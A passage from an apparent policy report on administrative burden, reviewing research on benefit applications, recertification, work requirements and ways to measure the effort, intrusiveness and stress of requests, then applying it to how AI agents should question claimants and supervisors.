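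Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982) that a burden can be useful even if it gives the government no information. They called such a burden an ordeal. Suppose one person would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another only 10, and the government can't tell them apart. If applying uses up 11 units, the first person still gains 89, but the second would lose 1 and so doesn't apply.

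The 11 units are wasted because nobody receives them. The ordeal is worthwhile only if the government can do enough good with the money it saves on the second person. Nichols and Zeckhauser show how this can work with a related restriction, an income limit. In their example, a tax on one worker funds a payment to another who earns half as much per hour. If the payment is too generous, the better-paid worker will work less to claim it too. The government can prevent this by paying only people who earn less than the poorer worker would otherwise choose to earn. It can then raise the payment from 1.25 to 1.575. The poorer worker ends up with less income but more free time, and is slightly better off overall.

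The restriction helps the poorer worker only because the government uses the savings to make a larger payment. An ordeal leaves every recipient worse off if the institution keeps the savings.

The argument also depends on who finds the ordeal hardest. Nichols and Zeckhauser write that restrictions must burden impostors substantially more than the intended recipients. A day in a queue may meet this condition, because a well-paid person loses more earnings than someone without a job, but a complicated form may not, because people who struggle with forms often struggle to earn a living too. In an appendix, Deshpande and Li show that in that case the same economic model gives the opposite result, and the ordeal keeps out the people who most need help.

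Even a well-designed ordeal can work badly for an individual. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe a girl with viral encephalitis who wanted to live at home but could get Medicaid only if she stayed in hospital, even though hospital care cost more. President Reagan had the rule waived for her. Nichols and Zeckhauser didn't object to the exception, but they thought the rule might still be efficient on average, since most people in great medical need would prefer to be in hospital anyway.

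### When applying becomes harder

Deshpande and Li tested the ordeal argument using the US Social Security Administration's closure of 118 local offices from 2000 onwards. Staff at these offices help people apply for disability benefits and often collect their medical records, but examiners elsewhere make the medical decision. A closure therefore made it harder to supply the proof without changing what people had to prove. Deshpande and Li compared postal areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later.

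After the closures, applications fell by 10% and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. Both effects lasted at least two years. In a typical area, 3.3 fewer people applied each quarter and 2.6 fewer received benefits. If examiners kept to the same standard, about four in five of the people who gave up would have qualified, compared with about 55% of ordinary applicants. The closures therefore deterred eligible people more than ineligible ones.

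The effect depended heavily on how severe the applicants' conditions were, which Deshpande and Li judged by the outcome of the application.

| Outcome of the application | Fall in applications |
|---|---|
| Never awarded benefits | 5% |
| Awarded benefits only after an appeal | 34% |
| Awarded benefits at the first decision, with recovery expected or possible | 17% |
| Awarded benefits at the first decision, with recovery not expected | 3% |

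The closures had little effect on people with the most severe conditions. Most of those who gave up had serious but less obvious conditions, and they tended to be poor. Applications fell by 14% among people who hadn't finished high school and 5% among college graduates. They fell by 11% among people who had earned less than $5,000 a year and 4% among those who had earned more than $25,000. The pattern would have been the reverse if ordeals mainly deterred people who earn more for their time.

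The extra effort was fairly small. People waited about five minutes longer at the remaining offices, and the nearest one was about ten minutes further away by car. The offices took 3.4 days longer to process an application. Crowding explained 54% of the fall in applications, longer drives explained only 4%, and other difficulties of switching offices explained the rest. People who gave up behaved as if an hour of their time were worth $100, far more than most of them could have earned. Some may have been confused or discouraged rather than short of time.

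Whether the closures did harm overall depends on who should receive benefits. By the government's standard, the closures' social costs were 5.4 times their benefits, and the net loss was $1.2 billion. If only people with the most severe conditions deserve help, the closures did more good than harm, because few of those people gave up and the government saved money on the others. Someone who thinks the official standard is too generous can therefore accept all of Deshpande and Li's measurements and still defend the burden.

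### When applying becomes easier

In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) studied the effect of making it easier to apply for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps). Their experiment included about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania aged 60 or over who probably qualified but weren't enrolled. A random third received a letter about their likely eligibility. Another third received a similar letter and could ring a charity whose staff would fill in the application and help them collect the documents. The remaining third received neither letter nor help.

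Nine months later, 6% of those who got neither the letter nor an offer of help had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got only the letter and 18% of those who could also get help. About three-quarters of applications succeeded in each group, so the extra applicants were about as likely to qualify as the usual ones. These people had been missing out on a benefit worth around $1,500 a year on average, partly because they didn't know about it and partly because applying was too much trouble.

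Other results from the same experiment support the ordeal argument. People who enrolled because of the letter or the help had higher incomes and were ill less often than those who enrolled without either. Among people who responded, then, the usual burden had mainly kept out the less needy. However, about 70% of those sent a letter never called, and they appeared needier than those who did. Help that reached them might have brought needier people into the programme instead.

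*Self-Targeting* describes an experiment in Indonesia that gives the argument clearer support. Some households had to apply for a welfare programme in person instead of being enrolled automatically. According to Deshpande and Li's summary, the requirement disproportionately screened out higher-income households. The type of burden may explain why the result differs from that of the US disability programme. Applying in person mostly takes time, while a disability claim also requires people to understand forms and gather medical evidence.

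### When people have to prove their eligibility again

Many programmes regularly ask recipients to prove that they still qualify, a process called recertification. In *Program Recertification Costs*, Homonoff and Somerville (2021) studied 39,360 SNAP recertifications in San Francisco between 2014 and 2016. Each household had to submit a form and proof of income, and complete an interview by the end of the month. The interviewer helped with the paperwork but didn't decide whether the household qualified.

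The office spread the first appointments over the month by working down a list of case numbers, so each household's date was effectively random. Households with the latest dates were 10.6 percentage points less likely to recertify than those with the earliest, a drop of 22% relative to the average success rate of 48%. The date would have made no difference if every household that failed to recertify had been ineligible. Households with late dates were just as likely to keep their first appointment, but if they missed it, they had only a few days to arrange another.

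Households that failed to recertify because of a late appointment lost an average of $550 in benefits over the following year. About three-quarters of them were back on the programme within weeks. The others stayed off it for more than a year and could lose up to about $2,000 per person. They were about as needy as the average participant, so the late appointments didn't selectively remove people who could manage without help. A household that leaves and returns can also cost the office twice as much to administer as one that recertifies.

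Recertification removed some people who no longer qualified. About 22% of households stayed off the programme for a year, and 15% of those had wages above the income limit when they left. That is about 3% of all households, or 6% of those that failed recertification. The true share of ineligible households is probably higher, because the wage records leave out pensions and other income. But 46% of the households that failed re-enrolled within 90 days, most of them within a month, which suggests that many had been eligible all along.

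### The Arkansas work requirement

In June 2018 Arkansas began requiring Medicaid recipients aged 30 to 49 to work twenty hours a week, take part in other approved activities or qualify for an exemption. By the time a federal judge suspended the rule in April 2019, 18,000 adults had lost their coverage, according to *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas*, by Sommers, Chen and colleagues. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which opposes such rules, calculates in *Pain But No Gain* that they made up one in four of those subject to the rule.

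Most of the people who lost coverage had probably complied or been entitled to an exemption. AJMC's *Study Finds No Change in Employment After Implementation of Medicaid Work Requirements* quotes an earlier study by Sommers and colleagues, which found that more than 95% of the people targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. If fewer than 5 in 100 broke the rule and 25 in 100 lost coverage, at least 20 of those 25 lost it without breaking the rule. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different data. The researchers found that many people didn't know about the rule or were confused about how to report their status, and AJMC adds that some had no internet access.

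Arkansas's Medicaid work requirement didn't noticeably increase employment. *The Impact of Arkansas Medicaid Work Requirements on Coverage and Employment* (2025) re-examined it with national survey data from 2016 to 2019 and estimated that employment fell by 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The requirement raised the share of people aged 30 to 49 without insurance by an estimated 4.4 points, and by 7.4 points among those below the poverty line. Coverage didn't change in exempt groups or other age groups, so a general decline in insurance is unlikely to explain the increase.

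Coverage also partly recovered after the judge's decision. MMIT's *Did Arkansas’ Medicaid Work Requirements Boost Employment?* reports that 70.5% of low-income adults aged 30 to 49 had Medicaid or public marketplace insurance in 2016. Two years later only 63.7% did, but by 2019 the share was back up to 66.1%.

Supporters of work requirements dispute how much harm the lost coverage did. The Paragon Health Institute argues that the link between insurance and health is weak and that work is associated with better health. The argument about work doesn't support the Arkansas rule, since employment didn't rise. The argument about insurance is a reason to doubt high estimates of deaths or illness, but people without insurance may still face large medical bills.

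### The 2026 roll-out of Medicaid work requirements

In July 2025 Congress passed a law that extends Medicaid work requirements to most of the country. States that have expanded Medicaid to more low-income adults must require many recipients aged 19 to 64 to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. Some groups, such as medically frail people, are exempt. States must begin by 1 January 2027 unless they receive an extension, but they may start earlier. Nebraska planned to start in May 2026.

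Under the law, states must use reliable information already available to them, such as payroll data, and avoid asking recipients for more where possible. If a state can't confirm that a recipient complies, it must give them 30 days to prove it. Supporters of acting first recommend that AI agents also search before they ask.

How many people this spares depends on the records. Payroll data cover employees well, but not people who volunteer or do casual work. Records can also arrive too late. Homonoff and Somerville explain that SNAP caseworkers in San Francisco had access to employers' wage reports but didn't use them to assess eligibility because of the delay. Wage reports also often omit hours worked. The law partly solves this by accepting a monthly income of at least $580, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage.

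Even when a state has good records, most of the people it asks for proof can be eligible. Suppose that 95 of every 100 recipients comply or are exempt, as in Arkansas, and that the state can confirm 80 of them from its data. It then has to ask only the remaining 20 for proof, but 15 of those 20 should keep their coverage. If those 15 are harder to reach or have more irregular jobs than the 80, they may be especially likely to lose it.

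### How demands affect stress

A demand for proof can also harm people who comply with it and keep their benefits. The best evidence comes from Denmark, where unemployed people normally have to apply for several jobs a week, record their applications and meet caseworkers. On 12 March 2020 the government suspended all these demands because of the pandemic but kept paying benefits. *Reducing Compliance Demands in Government Benefit Programs Improves the Psychological Well-Being* (Baekgaard, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2021) reports three studies that used this change.

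In the first study, 996 people with unemployment insurance answered survey questions about stress, stigma and control over their lives, and a random group of them read about the suspended demands first. The second compared about 1,000 people surveyed shortly before the suspension with about 1,600 surveyed afterwards. The third covered 784 people on a less generous benefit. It is the most reliable test of the real change because the researchers had randomly chosen in advance the date on which each person would receive the survey.

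In all three studies, people felt more in control of their lives when they faced fewer demands or had just read about the suspension. They also reported significantly less stress in all three, although the paper's abstract reports this result for only two. The studies found no clear effect on stigma.

The effects were small, at 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations where they were significant. Most of the stress presumably came from being unemployed and short of money, which the suspension didn't change. The lockdown probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the well-being of the Danish population as a whole worsened at the time. But the government lifted every demand at once, along with the threat of losing benefits, so the studies can't isolate the effect of a single request for a document.

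### What carries over to AI agents

These studies suggest that it was right to take abandonment seriously in the $200 example. Demanding a receipt in that example stopped being worthwhile at an abandonment rate of about 3%, and public programmes often lost more eligible people than that. The office closures reduced the number of recipients by 16%, and in Arkansas at least a fifth of the people subject to the work requirement appear to have lost coverage wrongly. Sending one receipt is much easier than applying for disability benefits, so fewer people may give up. But people asked for a receipt also have less reason to persist, because $200 is far less than a year of benefits.

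In an experiment reported in *Everyday Administrative Burdens and Inequality*, Martin, Delaney and Doyle (2022) asked 2,243 UK adults to imagine claiming a refund on a phone bill. Some read about a short form, and others about a more complicated or slower process. The second group said they would be less likely to claim. People may act differently when real money is at stake, but the result suggests that they abandon claims outside public benefits too.

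An agent shouldn't treat a missing reply as evidence that a claim is false, because eligible people often miss appointments and deadlines. In the San Francisco study, Homonoff and Somerville found that extra early alerts, such as text messages and voicemails, may have reduced the harm from late appointments. An agent could likewise send one reminder, and reopen the claim if the receipt arrives late.

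The ordeal argument is much harder to apply to the claim. Honest and dishonest claimants stand to gain the same $200, so the demand can't separate them by how much they want the money. It may not separate them by effort either, since forging a receipt can take less time than finding a real one. If the demand does deter false claims, the organisation keeps the savings, whereas the government in Nichols and Zeckhauser's example passed them on to the recipient.

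An agent also has more freedom than a caseworker. Federal rules required every SNAP household in San Francisco to complete an interview at least once a year, even if there was little doubt about its income. An agent can limit its demands to claims it can't settle by searching records. If it does this well, it should drive away fewer honest people than these programmes did. It loses this advantage if its principal insists on a receipt for every claim.

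Users who find a personal assistant's questions tiresome can switch to another product, but people who depend on food benefits or health insurance can't take their application to a competitor. The claimant is more like a benefit recipient, because only the organisation can reimburse her. If she gives up, its records will contain an unpaid claim without a receipt, just as they would if she had invented the purchase.

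## Whether effort, intrusiveness and stress can be measured

An AI agent that handles refunds for an airline might write to a passenger, "Please send your date of birth." If the airline refunds tickets when a close relative has died, the agent might also write, "Please send proof of your bereavement." Both requests are six words long and easy to read. The passenger can answer the first in five seconds. For the second, she may have to order a copy of the death certificate and find another document showing she was related to the person who died. The certificate may state the cause of death, and she has to do all this while grieving.

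An organisation needs to measure the burden of requests separately from their benefits if it wants to weigh one against the other or limit the most burdensome requests.

### Counts, response times and burden hours

The simplest measure is the number of questions. Software can count them exactly and anyone can check the result, but a request for a date of birth counts the same as a request for proof of bereavement. In the human test of the user-attention cost, Zhang and colleagues also compared conversations with different numbers of optional questions. Excluding ties, annotators found the questions more burdensome in the conversation with more of them 91% of the time, but found that conversation more burdensome overall only 63% of the time.

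Response time separates the two requests better, although it's hard to decide what to time. The interval between request and reply includes nights, weekends and the wait for the certificate to arrive. The time the passenger spends on the reply page leaves out her search for the documents. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, note that response times in a chat include the time the chatbot takes to write its next question.

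US federal agencies report burden in hours. They multiply the number of respondents by the number of responses each gives in a year and by the average time per response. If an expenses office asks 10,000 claimants for one receipt each, and finding it takes half an hour on average, the burden is:

*10,000 respondents × 1 response × 0.5 hours = 5,000 hours*

At $29 an hour, 5,000 burden hours come to $145,000. Governments can use such totals to compare forms and set targets. The website ResponsiveGov (2025) reports that the Department of Homeland Security removed 21 million burden hours across its agencies. Martin and colleagues cite an estimate that Americans spend more than 11 billion hours a year on federal paperwork, or roughly 33 hours per resident.

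Agencies usually estimate the average time themselves, so the total may be wrong. The total can also fall because people give up. If 1,500 of the 10,000 claimants give up as soon as they read the demand, the remaining 8,500 spend only 4,250 hours on it. An office with a target for reducing burden hours would appear to have made progress, although it had driven people away.

An hour of paperwork can also feel very different depending on what it is for. Martin and colleagues asked UK adults how long they had recently spent on ten kinds of administrative task and how they had felt while doing them. Government benefits tasks and childcare tasks both took up a lot of time for the people who did them, but childcare tasks were among the most pleasant of the ten kinds and benefits tasks were among the least pleasant.

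### Why faster work can mean more stress

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) found that time and stress can even move in opposite directions. Forty-eight people, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager just back from holiday, and each answered three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" interrupted about every two minutes by telephone or instant message. The supervisor's questions were about human resources in one set, such as how many people were in the department that day, and about unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to buy for 240 employees.

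The table shows the average results. The time excludes the interruptions themselves, and participants rated stress, frustration and effort from 1 to 20.

| | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Stress | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

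Participants answered the emails about 10% faster when the supervisor kept interrupting them, and they made no more errors. Mark and colleagues suggest that participants worked faster to make up for the time they expected to lose. Their emails were also 4–7% shorter, which may explain part of the time saved. An employer who measured only the time spent on emails would conclude that the interruptions had helped, although participants found the work more stressful and frustrating.

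Few agents would interrupt anyone every two minutes, so the increase in stress is probably larger than a typical agent would cause. The experiment also lasted only about an hour and a half, so Mark and colleagues couldn't tell whether people would get used to the interruptions or find them harder to bear over time.

### Asking people how demanding a task was

The ratings in that experiment came from a modified version of the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that NASA researchers developed in the 1980s. Right after a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. Mark and colleagues added a question about stress because the original doesn't include one.

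NASA-TLX is quick and suits almost any task. Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) report in *Synthetic TLX* that nearly 10% of the papers at CHI 2024, a leading conference on how people use computers, relied on it. But Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, doubt that it works well for computer tasks. They note that one review found 68 definitions of mental workload. When they tested NASA-TLX and a newer workload questionnaire on a typical computer task, they found little evidence that the two agreed, as two measures of workload should, or that either was sensitive to the differences that matter to researchers.

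The questionnaire did detect the effect of frequent interruptions when the same people rated all three conditions. It therefore seems more useful for comparing the burden of two versions of a request than for measuring the absolute burden of either.

Combining the six ratings into one score may also obscure the individual sources of workload, according to a warning cited in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025). Suppose the bereaved passenger rates her frustration at 90 out of 100 but gives the other five scales an average of only 18, because photographing a certificate is easy. Her overall average is 30, the same as for someone who rates a dull form at 30 on every scale.

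Kuo and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could predict the ratings before anyone did the task, which would let an agent compare two drafts of a request before sending either. They had 162 people write emails, shop on a website or talk to an agent. Each person did an ordinary version of the task, an inherently more complex one, and one with unnecessary obstacles. The AI's predictions came closest to people's ratings when it played a human character and carried out the task itself, but it was sensitive to different sources of difficulty than people were. The email and shopping tasks used invented documents and accounts, so they provide little evidence about requests for a person's own records.

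### A short scale for administrative burden

Scholars of public administration have developed a scale that is closer to what a claims agent needs. Its three questions cover how hard it was to find information about a programme (learning costs), how hard it was to complete the paperwork, provide proof and attend interviews (compliance costs), and how frustrated people felt (psychological costs). The scholars tested the questions on about 3,800 users of SNAP, the US food benefit.

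People in poorer health or with more money worries reported greater burdens, as expected from earlier research. A single question about the overall experience gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two measures. An organisation that can ask only one question could use this one, but it would learn less about what to fix.

The scale has limits as a measure for AI agents. It covers a whole application or renewal, and may not work as well for a single message. The participants came from an online panel, so they were presumably comfortable with computers. Its developers also tried questions about stress, respect and feeling in control, but left them out of the final scale because frustration fitted better with the other two items. The Danish suspension of demands on unemployed people mainly reduced their stress and increased their sense of control, so the short scale might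 have missed much of that benefit.

A burden scale can measure experience only if the people answering it have been through the process. *Development of a scale to measure perceived administrative burden* presents a scale for the wider public, which can record, for example, what a wealthy person thinks welfare applicants go through. Researchers can use it to study political opinion, but an organisation can't use it to find out what its own claimants experienced.

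Sensors can measure stress without asking people about it. *The Cost of Email Use in the Workplace* (2016) used biosensors, computer logs and daily surveys to study 40 office workers over two working weeks, and found that people who spent more time on email were more stressed. Sensors may suit a small study of employees who volunteer, but asking a bereaved passenger to wear one would be more intrusive than asking for the certificate.

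### What drop-out and short answers reveal

Survey researchers usually divide respondent burden into the length of an interview, the effort it takes, the stress it causes and how often they approach the same person. They have no single standard scale for burden, so they often ask people to rate the interview at the end and count how many quit early. Recent experiments with AI interviewers show that researchers need both measures.

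Barari and colleagues, at the research organisation NORC, had a chatbot interview about 1,800 US adults. One group answered standard questions. In a second, the chatbot asked people to confirm its interpretation of their answers, and in a third it asked them for more detail. Requests for more detail lengthened the average interview from three minutes to six, but lowered ratings of ease, frustration and satisfaction by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

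Those ratings are almost certainly too favourable, because people who quit never gave one. About 7% of the standard group (43 people) dropped out, compared with about 13% (88 people) of one of the groups with follow-up questions. The ratings alone would not have shown this difference. The paper contradicts itself on whether confirmations or requests for detail led those 88 people to quit.

*AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) found further signs of fatigue when an AI interviewed people in Germany about migration. People who had to speak rather than type dropped out most often. Those who typed gave shorter and shorter answers after about the tenth exchange. On most points, people who finished rated the AI interview at least as highly as an ordinary survey, yet many would have preferred the survey next time. Asking people whether they would choose to repeat a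 process may therefore reveal a burden that their ratings don't show.

Answer length alone doesn't measure effort. Spoken interviews produced about twice as many words as typed ones, but took less time on average. A decline in answer length within one conversation is more informative, and software can detect it without asking the respondent anything.

When respondents need the money, a low drop-out rate is also poor evidence that a demand is easy. People can leave an online survey and lose a few dollars at most, but a claimant who can't afford to lose $200 may complete a process she finds very unpleasant.

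### Measuring intrusiveness

None of these measures records loss of privacy. NASA-TLX has no question about it, and neither does the short scale tested on SNAP users. Researchers have validated questionnaires on how much people worry about privacy in general, but a person's general attitude can't show whether a particular request was too intrusive.

If Nissenbaum is right that intrusiveness depends on who asks and why, an organisation has to ask people to rate specific combinations of information, recipient and purpose, instead of giving each type of information a fixed sensitivity score.

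People may also feel differently about a question when an AI asks it instead of a person. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), an AI conducted a 30-minute telephone survey of 123 questions, and some respondents felt more comfortable speaking to it than to a human interviewer. Respondents given a shorter survey were more likely to feel at least as comfortable with the AI as with a human. People's ratings of a question asked by a human clerk may therefore not hold when an agent asks it.

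Survey researchers often treat skipped answers as a sign that a question is sensitive. This works only if people can refuse without losing anything. If an airline won't give a refund without proof of bereavement, almost every passenger who wants the refund will send the proof, and the low refusal rate will make the demand look acceptable.

Offering people a choice of documents reveals more about how much they value their privacy. Suppose a claimant can prove her $200 purchase with either a receipt or a card statement. She has the statement to hand, but spends 20 minutes getting a duplicate receipt from the shop so that she doesn't have to reveal her other spending. If her time is worth $29 an hour, keeping the statement private is worth at least about $10 to her. This method doesn't work when only one document will do, such as a death certificate.

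An organisation can also count what a document exposes. If a card statement lists 60 purchases and the agent needs one, the other 59 are exposed even though they have nothing to do with the claim. The audit in *AgentPrivArena* similarly treats everything a search tool returns as exposed. Such a count is objective, but it treats a clinic visit and a cup of coffee as equally private.

Measures of intrusiveness are less developed than measures of effort or stress. An organisation can write a sensible question, such as "How comfortable were you giving us this document for this purpose?", but it would have to test for itself whether the answers are reliable.

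### Rating the transcript or asking the respondent

Research on AI agents mostly measures how good a question looks to someone reading the conversation, rather than the effort, intrusiveness or stress involved in answering it. In *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (2026), an AI judge scores the questions after a simulated conversation. According to the paper, such judges can favour longer answers or those in a particular position, and researchers need to check them against human judgements.

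Those people are usually outside raters. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) found that human annotators and an AI judge agreed on the quality of clarifying questions 84% of the time. In *CLAIM* (2026), three experts and a group of general users compared the outputs of different models, and their preferences broadly matched those of GPT-5. These results suggest that an AI can stand in for a person who reads the questions, but they don't show that either can tell how long the respondent spent looking for a document or how she felt about sending it.

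In the bereavement example, a judge would probably rate the request highly. The request is clear, the airline's rules require the proof, and only the passenger can supply it.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, asked people whether answering an assistant's questions took extra effort. They gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or renting a flat. The assistant asked half of the participants two multiple-choice questions before making a recommendation. Only 17% of this group thought that answering took extra effort, and the group as a whole was more satisfied than the group without questions.

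But two of the three recommendations each participant saw broke a stated requirement. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it personally, then recommend a self-install lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the recommendations, compared with 81 seconds for those who had not. They also accepted more of the flawed recommendations unchanged, 52% compared with 39%.

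The questions may have made people feel the assistant had already dealt with the matter. The recommendations also matched their stated preferences, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal answer. Either way, an organisation that measured only effort and satisfaction would have missed the mistakes.

Answers that take almost no effort can be careless. In a survey by Barari and colleagues, a chatbot guessed why people felt as they did about the economy and asked them to confirm its guess. They said yes 96% of the time, but independent coders agreed with only 67% of a sample of the guesses. Some people were probably being agreeable, which is a risk for any agent that relies on quick confirmations.

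### A minimum set of measures

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, commissioned a study of how those agencies reduce burdens on the public. The scholars who conducted it write in The Regulatory Review that no single measure of burden is likely to suffice, and they recommend combining several. ACUS's *Identifying and Reducing Burdens on the Public in Administrative Processes* recommends that the White House's Office of Management and Budget give agencies more guidance on measuring burden.

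An organisation that uses an agent could start by logging three things about every request:

- which facts or documents the agent asked for, and how many;
- whether the person could refuse, and what they would lose by refusing;
- whether they replied, asked for help or stopped replying.

It could then put a few questions to a random sample of respondents, including people who stopped replying:

- How many minutes did the request take, including time away from the screen, and did it cost any money?
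- How frustrating or upsetting was it?
- How comfortable were you giving us this information for this purpose?

This would add very little burden. If 500 of the 10,000 claimants in the earlier example each spent a minute on the questions, the total would be about eight hours, compared with 5,000 hours spent on the receipts.

The organisation should report the answers separately and show how they vary. An average of half an hour could mean that everyone needed half an hour, or that most people needed five minutes and a few needed a whole day. The organisation can reasonably express both time and money in dollars. Ratings of distress and discomfort can show that one request is worse than another, but someone still has to decide how many dollars a very upsetting request should count for.

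A limit doesn't need that conversion. The airline could, for example, require staff to approve any type of request that more than one in ten respondents find very upsetting. Asking for proof of bereavement might well need approval, while asking for a date of birth almost certainly wouldn't.

These measures would still miss people who read the rules and never applied, since the agent never sent them a request. Some of those who gave up won't answer the survey, and they may be the people who found the demand hardest. Ratings are also hard to compare between people, because one person's "very frustrating" may be another's "slightly". Baekgaard and colleagues found that experiences of burden differed considerably between countries, so results from one country may not hold in another.

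The survey wouldn't capture a leak of the death certificate two years later, or the other demands the passenger faces while dealing with the airline. Martin and colleagues found that UK adults spend about an hour a day on administrative tasks. After a death, the passenger may have to send the same certificate to a bank, a pension provider and an insurer, but the airline's records will show only its own request.

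## Requests to busy supervisors, outsiders and people least able to answer

An airline can't see the other forms a bereaved passenger has to fill in that week, but a company whose agents all question the same employee can see every question and decide which to ask and in what order. Wang and colleagues worked out how a company should do this. They cite an internal study at Anthropic in which employees managed competing requests from agents and built tools to sort them, so the problem already arises in practice.

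### Searching, asking or carrying on

In their model, each agent has one task and lacks one fact it needs for that task. In each period, the agent can either search existing records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the supervisor a question and keep searching or working while it waits. The supervisor is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

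The total penalty has four parts: one for each period in which a task is unfinished, one for each search, one for each question sent, and one for each answer. Questions and answers have separate penalties because an agent can withdraw its question if it finds the fact before the supervisor replies. The supervisor has then been interrupted but doesn't have to answer.

The agent doesn't know whether the records contain the fact. Let *p* be the probability that they do, and α the chance that a single search finds the fact if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

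*q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ ÷ (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)*

With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 0.30 chance of success. The chance falls to 0.21 after one failure and 0.14 after two, because each failure makes it more likely that the fact isn't in the records. By then, the probability that it is there has dropped from 0.60 to 0.27.

How long the agent should search before asking depends on the penalties used in training. Suppose the supervisor is free half the time, and the penalties are 1 for each period of delay, 1 for an answer and 0.1 for a search. An agent with no other work left should ask immediately if the penalty for a notification is 1.5 or less. It should ask after one failed search if that penalty is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. Once it has asked, it should keep searching whenever the supervisor is busy, until five searches have failed.

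An agent should often ask sooner when it has other work to do. Suppose an agent is writing a sales report and needs to know which time zone to use, and one search will show whether the records contain the answer. If the rest of the report is finished, the agent loses nothing by searching first. If it still has code to write, a search would delay the code, whereas the supervisor could answer while the agent writes it. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a single unit of remaining work changes the best first step from searching to asking, and the chance that the supervisor has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

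The option to withdraw questions also encourages the agent to ask early, because it can still find the fact itself after asking. In the same example, the option reduces the total cost only slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55. Faster completion and fewer searches save 0.80, but extra notifications and answers add 0.75. The supervisor therefore does more work so that the tasks finish sooner. That is reasonable if the supervisor wants the tasks done, but much less so if someone else benefits.

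These results weaken the case for a strict limit on questions. An agent that asks more often may be using the supervisor's time well, and a limit could make it run searches that delay its work.

### Which question to answer first

When several agents are waiting, no method of scoring each question on its own urgency and answering the highest first will always give the supervisor the best order. Wang and colleagues prove this using an example with three tasks.

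Suppose the first task is an urgent sales report, and there is a 75% chance that the records contain the time zone it needs. The second task is a checkout page, which is a quarter as urgent, and there is a 10% chance that the records contain the answer to its question. If these are the only two tasks, the supervisor should answer the question about the report first, because the expected total is then 6.10, compared with 6.14 in the opposite order.

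If a third task arrives that is less urgent than the first two and has a question only the supervisor can answer, the supervisor should now start with the checkout, which brings the expected total to 7.36 instead of 7.65. Meanwhile, the report's agent searches for the time zone and probably finds it, which leaves the supervisor free to answer the third question. The first two tasks haven't changed, so a score that looks at each task separately can't produce both orders.

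Calculating the best order exactly becomes impractical as tasks accumulate, so Wang and colleagues propose the Pairwise Coordination Policy, which solves the problem exactly for each task and each pair of tasks. For each pair, it calculates how much the total penalty rises when the two tasks share a supervisor instead of having one each. Suppose two agents can only wait for a supervisor who is free half the time, and their delays carry penalties of 4 and 1 per period. The supervisor should answer the agent with the higher penalty first, so the other waits two extra periods on average, and sharing adds 2 to the total. The policy adds these increases to the penalty for each task on its own and chooses the next step with the lowest estimated total.

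Wang and colleagues compared it with simpler methods on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks.

| Method | Average cost above the optimum | Average saving from using the Pairwise Coordination Policy instead |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination Policy | 0.07% | – |
| Each agent considers only its own task | 1.24% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 28.7% |
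| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 30.6% |

The savings of 18–31% come mostly from replacing crude rules. An agent that carefully weighs its own search, delay and question does nearly as well without coordination between agents, which adds about 1% on average. Coordination helps more when more agents share the supervisor, and it saved 12.1% with 48 tasks.

The costs also come mostly from delay rather than burden on the supervisor. In a case study, language-model agents chose suppliers for four purchases. When the supervisor was always available, asking every question had a total cost of 13.4, of which notifications and answers made up only 2.4. When the supervisor was rarely available and searching had a high cost, the policy asked 3.0 questions per set of tasks instead of 4.0, and its total cost was 11.2% lower than when each agent considered only its own task. That percentage is uncertain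 because there were ten sets of tasks and the results varied widely, although the model predicted a similar 9.4%.

The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, and that agents never act on a guess. It therefore can't show whether an agent should make an attempt and let the supervisor correct it. It also assumes that the system has accurate estimates of how likely a search is to succeed and how often the supervisor is free. Underestimating the supervisor's availability by 20 percentage points left the policy's cost 0.74% above the optimum on average for sets of four tasks, and about 10% above it in the worst case. Real supervisors often answer several questions in one sitting, which the model doesn't allow. The model also gives the same weight to the tenth interruption of an afternoon as to the first, although people may find the tenth much harder to bear.

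### People outside the task

A company has a reason to count its own supervisors' time as a cost because it pays for that time, but it doesn't pay for an outsider's. If notifications and answers cost the company nothing, an agent that minimises the company's costs should ask strangers straight away, even when a cheap search would probably find the answer.

Rachel, a voice agent that phoned Irish pubs to ask the price of Guinness, is the clearest documented case of an agent asking strangers for information. Tech.eu's *Meet Rachel* (2026) reports that Ireland's statistics office had stopped tracking pint prices 14 years earlier, so there was no comprehensive record to search. Laois Nationalist's *AI chatbot discovers Laois is cheapest on average for pint of Guinness* reports that about 2,000 of the 3,000 pubs answered and more than 1,000 gave a price.

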